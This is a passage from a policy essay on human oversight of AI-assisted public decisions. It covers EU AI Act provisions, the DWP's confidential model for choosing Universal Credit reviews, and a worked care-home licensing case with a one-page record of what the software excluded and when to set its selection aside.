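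The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers systems that help a person decide as well as those that decide alone. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging how reliable evidence is in criminal investigations, helping authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and helping courts research and interpret facts and law. The Act doesn't apply to the British care regulator, and its high-risk list doesn't include revoking a care home's licence.

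Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. An official can ignore a score, but to disregard a selection she needs access to what it left out. A supplier who took Article 14 seriously would therefore provide something like Marsh's panel.

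Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person adversely affected by a decision ask the authority for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right applies even when a person made the decision. The Act also requires authorities to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, whereas Canada's immigration department deletes Chinook's output daily. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little effect before then.

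A supplier can avoid most of these duties under Article 6(3), which exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One ground for the exemption is that the system only performs a task preparatory to an assessment. The Act's preamble gives the example of file-handling software that indexes, searches and processes text. Another ground is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, and the preamble's examples include detecting duplicates. A supplier that sold the care-home system to an asylum authority could argue that nearly every stage of it fits one of these grounds.

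The preamble justifies the exemption for preparatory software on the ground that its possible effect on the later assessment is very low. An index meets that description because the official can still open everything in the file. A tool that hides nine-tenths of the file does not, because she can't assess what she never sees, and a summary that she reads instead of the interview is hardly better. The wording leaves room for argument, and courts may interpret it more favourably to suppliers. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

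Suppliers make this assessment themselves and must document it before they sell the system. An authority that buys the system should ask for the document and check whether it mentions omissions. If the supplier considered only whether the tool recommends outcomes, it left out the main way sorting a file can affect those outcomes.

### Secrecy about the selection of benefit claims

Authorities sometimes have a legitimate reason to say little about why a case was selected. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people receive the right amount of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will always decide the selected cases, and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to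 protect the integrity of the benefit system.

UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that the department told an MP in October that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true even if a model selects claims for review, because a review can also find an innocent mistake or an underpayment. But a claimant who read only that answer would not learn that a model might select her for a review.

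Being selected for review affects claimants whatever the review finds. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab, cited in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, say the department re-examines more than a million awards a year. Claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, some of it years old, or risk losing the benefit. They often do not understand why the department chose them. Only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. On those figures, at least 790,000 people a year are reviewed although their payments are correct.

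A selection that leads to an error in one case out of five does not settle the outcome as SCHUFA's score did. It is harder to say whether the review itself affects people seriously enough to make the selection a significant decision. The argument that it does was stronger when the department paused claims while it checked those its software had flagged, because the flag itself could then stop payment. The department has since ended the practice, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

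Secrecy about what the model uses can help prevent fraud only when claimants can change or misstate the facts in question. If fraudsters knew that the model picked out claims above a certain amount, they could claim slightly less, but nobody can avoid a review by learning that it uses age. Characteristics like age have caused most of the concern. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* says that an earlier system, which looked for fraud in requests for advance payments, discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The department could say whether the new model uses such characteristics without helping fraudsters.

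It could also publish results. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the department released a fairness assessment of the advances model, and the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests. The department could publish figures like these for each group of claimants without revealing its criteria. According to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), a minister said in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose these reviews, so the new trial has a rough benchmark.

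The department should also say how much it expects to lose through disclosure, because it is hard to weigh the claim that secrecy protects public money without a figure. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the advances model directly saved less than £5 million in three years. The department credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud, and the new model may do better.

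A claimant under review needs to know which facts the department doubts, such as her rent or her savings, so she can tell which documents will answer the doubt. She doesn't need the model's weights. Telling her which facts are in doubt doesn't let her avoid the review, because the department has already selected her. If some criteria must stay secret, the department could disclose them to a regulator or court instead, as in the Austrian case.

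The care regulator has a similar timing problem. If it announced its query and its 1,000 places while documents were still arriving, a party could exploit that information. Once the selection is fixed, the regulator has little reason to keep either from the owner.

### A one-page record

The authority can meet most of these demands with one page for each case. Marsh's might look like this.

| Entry | Marsh's record |
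|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2, with the text-recognition, ranking and summary models then in use |
| Query | "Residents not given medication, no nurse on duty at night", written from the allegation |
| Cutoff | The 1,000 highest-ranked of 10,000 documents. The summary model received about the first 500 and had instructions to give the evidence "for" each allegation |
| Excluded | 9,000 documents, listed in an annex, including 120 handwritten items |
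| Sampling result | 600 excluded documents read and 6 found relevant; estimated recall 77% (61–90%) |
| Sources read | Rota and medication charts for the eleven nights; the care assistant's statement and withdrawal; all 120 handwritten items; hospital timesheets |
| Departures from the selection | Added the nurse's letter, which the software misread. Added the withdrawal email, which the summary omitted |
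| Reasons | "The rota names no nurse for the eleven nights. A nurse wrote that she worked them, but timesheets put her at a hospital forty miles away. The care assistant told me that the manager dictated her withdrawal, and I believe her. I rely on her statement only for the four nights she worked. The home was not safely staffed, which is a ground for revoking the licence." |

The software can fill in the first four entries, and the people who read the sample can fill in the fifth. Marsh has to write the other three herself before she signs. If software drafted her reasons, they would reveal as little about her thinking as the reasons the Minister adopted in *McQueen* revealed about his. She keeps her reasons short but explains why she did not accept the two documents that most help the home.

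The authority should keep the scans, the annex and the exact text that each model received, so that somebody can repeat the selection. An authority that rents its model over the internet can't keep a copy of the model, but it can keep the inputs, outputs and version name, and repeat the selection for as long as the supplier offers that version.

Officials will sometimes fill in such a page out of habit. A supervisor can easily check the list of sources read against the software's log of opened documents. The log can show that Marsh opened the letter, but not that she thought about it.

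Doyle could complete the page too, but she would have to write "not known" under "excluded" and "none" under both "sampling result" and "departures". Those answers would be useful because her manager would see before she signed that she could not check the selection, and a court would see afterwards that the basic version of the software had prevented her from doing so.

### How the owner could use the record

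The authority should send the owner the record with its proposed decision, while Marsh can still change her mind. It may have to hide the names of relatives and staff who complained in confidence. It could usually protect them, and still let the owner know that a letter exists, with an entry such as "relative of a resident, letter, two pages". If even that would identify somebody, a court could read the full entry and decide how much the owner may see.

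The owner can test several things in Marsh's record. She rejected the nurse's letter because of the timesheets, so he can ask whether the hospital recorded the shifts nurses worked or only the shifts they booked. If it recorded only bookings, the nurse may have swapped shifts and been at the home after all. He can point out that the search query was based on the allegation and ask for a second search, which would take minutes, for evidence that residents did receive their medication. He can also send the authority the names of everyone who worked nights or visited in January and ask it to search the excluded documents for those names.

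He would learn from Doyle's record that nobody knew what the system had left out. His solicitor could then ask whether any of the night staff had written to the authority, and the authority would find the letter if it honestly tried to answer. If it refused to look, the solicitor could put that specific failure before a judge. Without the record, the solicitor could offer only a general suspicion of the software, and the Canadian court gave little weight to such suspicion in *Mehrara*.

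An owner without a solicitor may not know what 77 per cent recall means, so the authority should add a plain sentence: "Our software probably left out about 90 relevant documents, and we have not found all of them." The owner knows his own home and may be able to say where the documents still missing are likely to be.

### When to set the selection aside

Reading all 10,000 documents at five minutes each would take about 833 hours, or nearly four weeks for six people. That is expensive but not absurd when the alternative is to close somebody's home on a bad selection. A smaller repair will often do. If the software fails only on handwriting, Marsh can read the handwritten items and keep the rest of the selection. She should set it aside and have people read the file if any of these conditions holds:

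- Nobody can list what the system excluded.
- The sample falls short of the limit that the authority set beforehand, and a better query or scan does not correct it.
- An important document turns up among the excluded ones, and nobody can find out why it was there or which others the same fault affected.
- A party seems to have manipulated the ranking, for example with hidden text or hundreds of near-identical papers.
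- The file is small enough to read in the time available.

If her manager allows neither the reading nor a postponement, she should refuse to sign and should record the reason. If residents may be in danger in the meantime, she can use whatever temporary powers the statute gives her, such as restricting admissions, and finish the reading before she makes a permanent order.

The agency decides whether to withdraw the tool, and it needs evidence from many files to do so. The head of the DWP, Dame Sarah Healey, said the department would consider alternatives if its review model did not perform as expected, according to IBTimes UK. This promise is sensible, but outsiders can hold the department to it only if the department publishes what it expects. It could commit to stopping the trial if no more than 21 per cent of the model's reviews find errors, or if the model selects correctly paid disabled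 claimants much more often than other correctly paid claimants.

The care regulator should withdraw its system if recall stays below the limit after repairs, or if the system keeps losing one group's evidence and the regulator has no way to send that evidence to a person. It should also withdraw the system if officials tested on practice files still miss most of the planted omissions, even with an index and a search panel. If the supplier changes the model without notice, or won't provide what the regulator needs to explain a selection, either would be reason enough to end the contract, because the regulator could not meet its own obligations.

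The replacement needs sampling too, because people can miss most of the relevant documents without realising it, as the lawyers in the 1985 study did. The authority may only have to switch off the cutoff and the summary. It could keep the index and the search function, which just help officials find documents.

Withdrawal does not help homes that have already lost their licences. If the authority has kept its records, it can search them for every revocation made with the version that misread handwriting, identify the cases in which nobody opened the handwritten items, and reopen those first.
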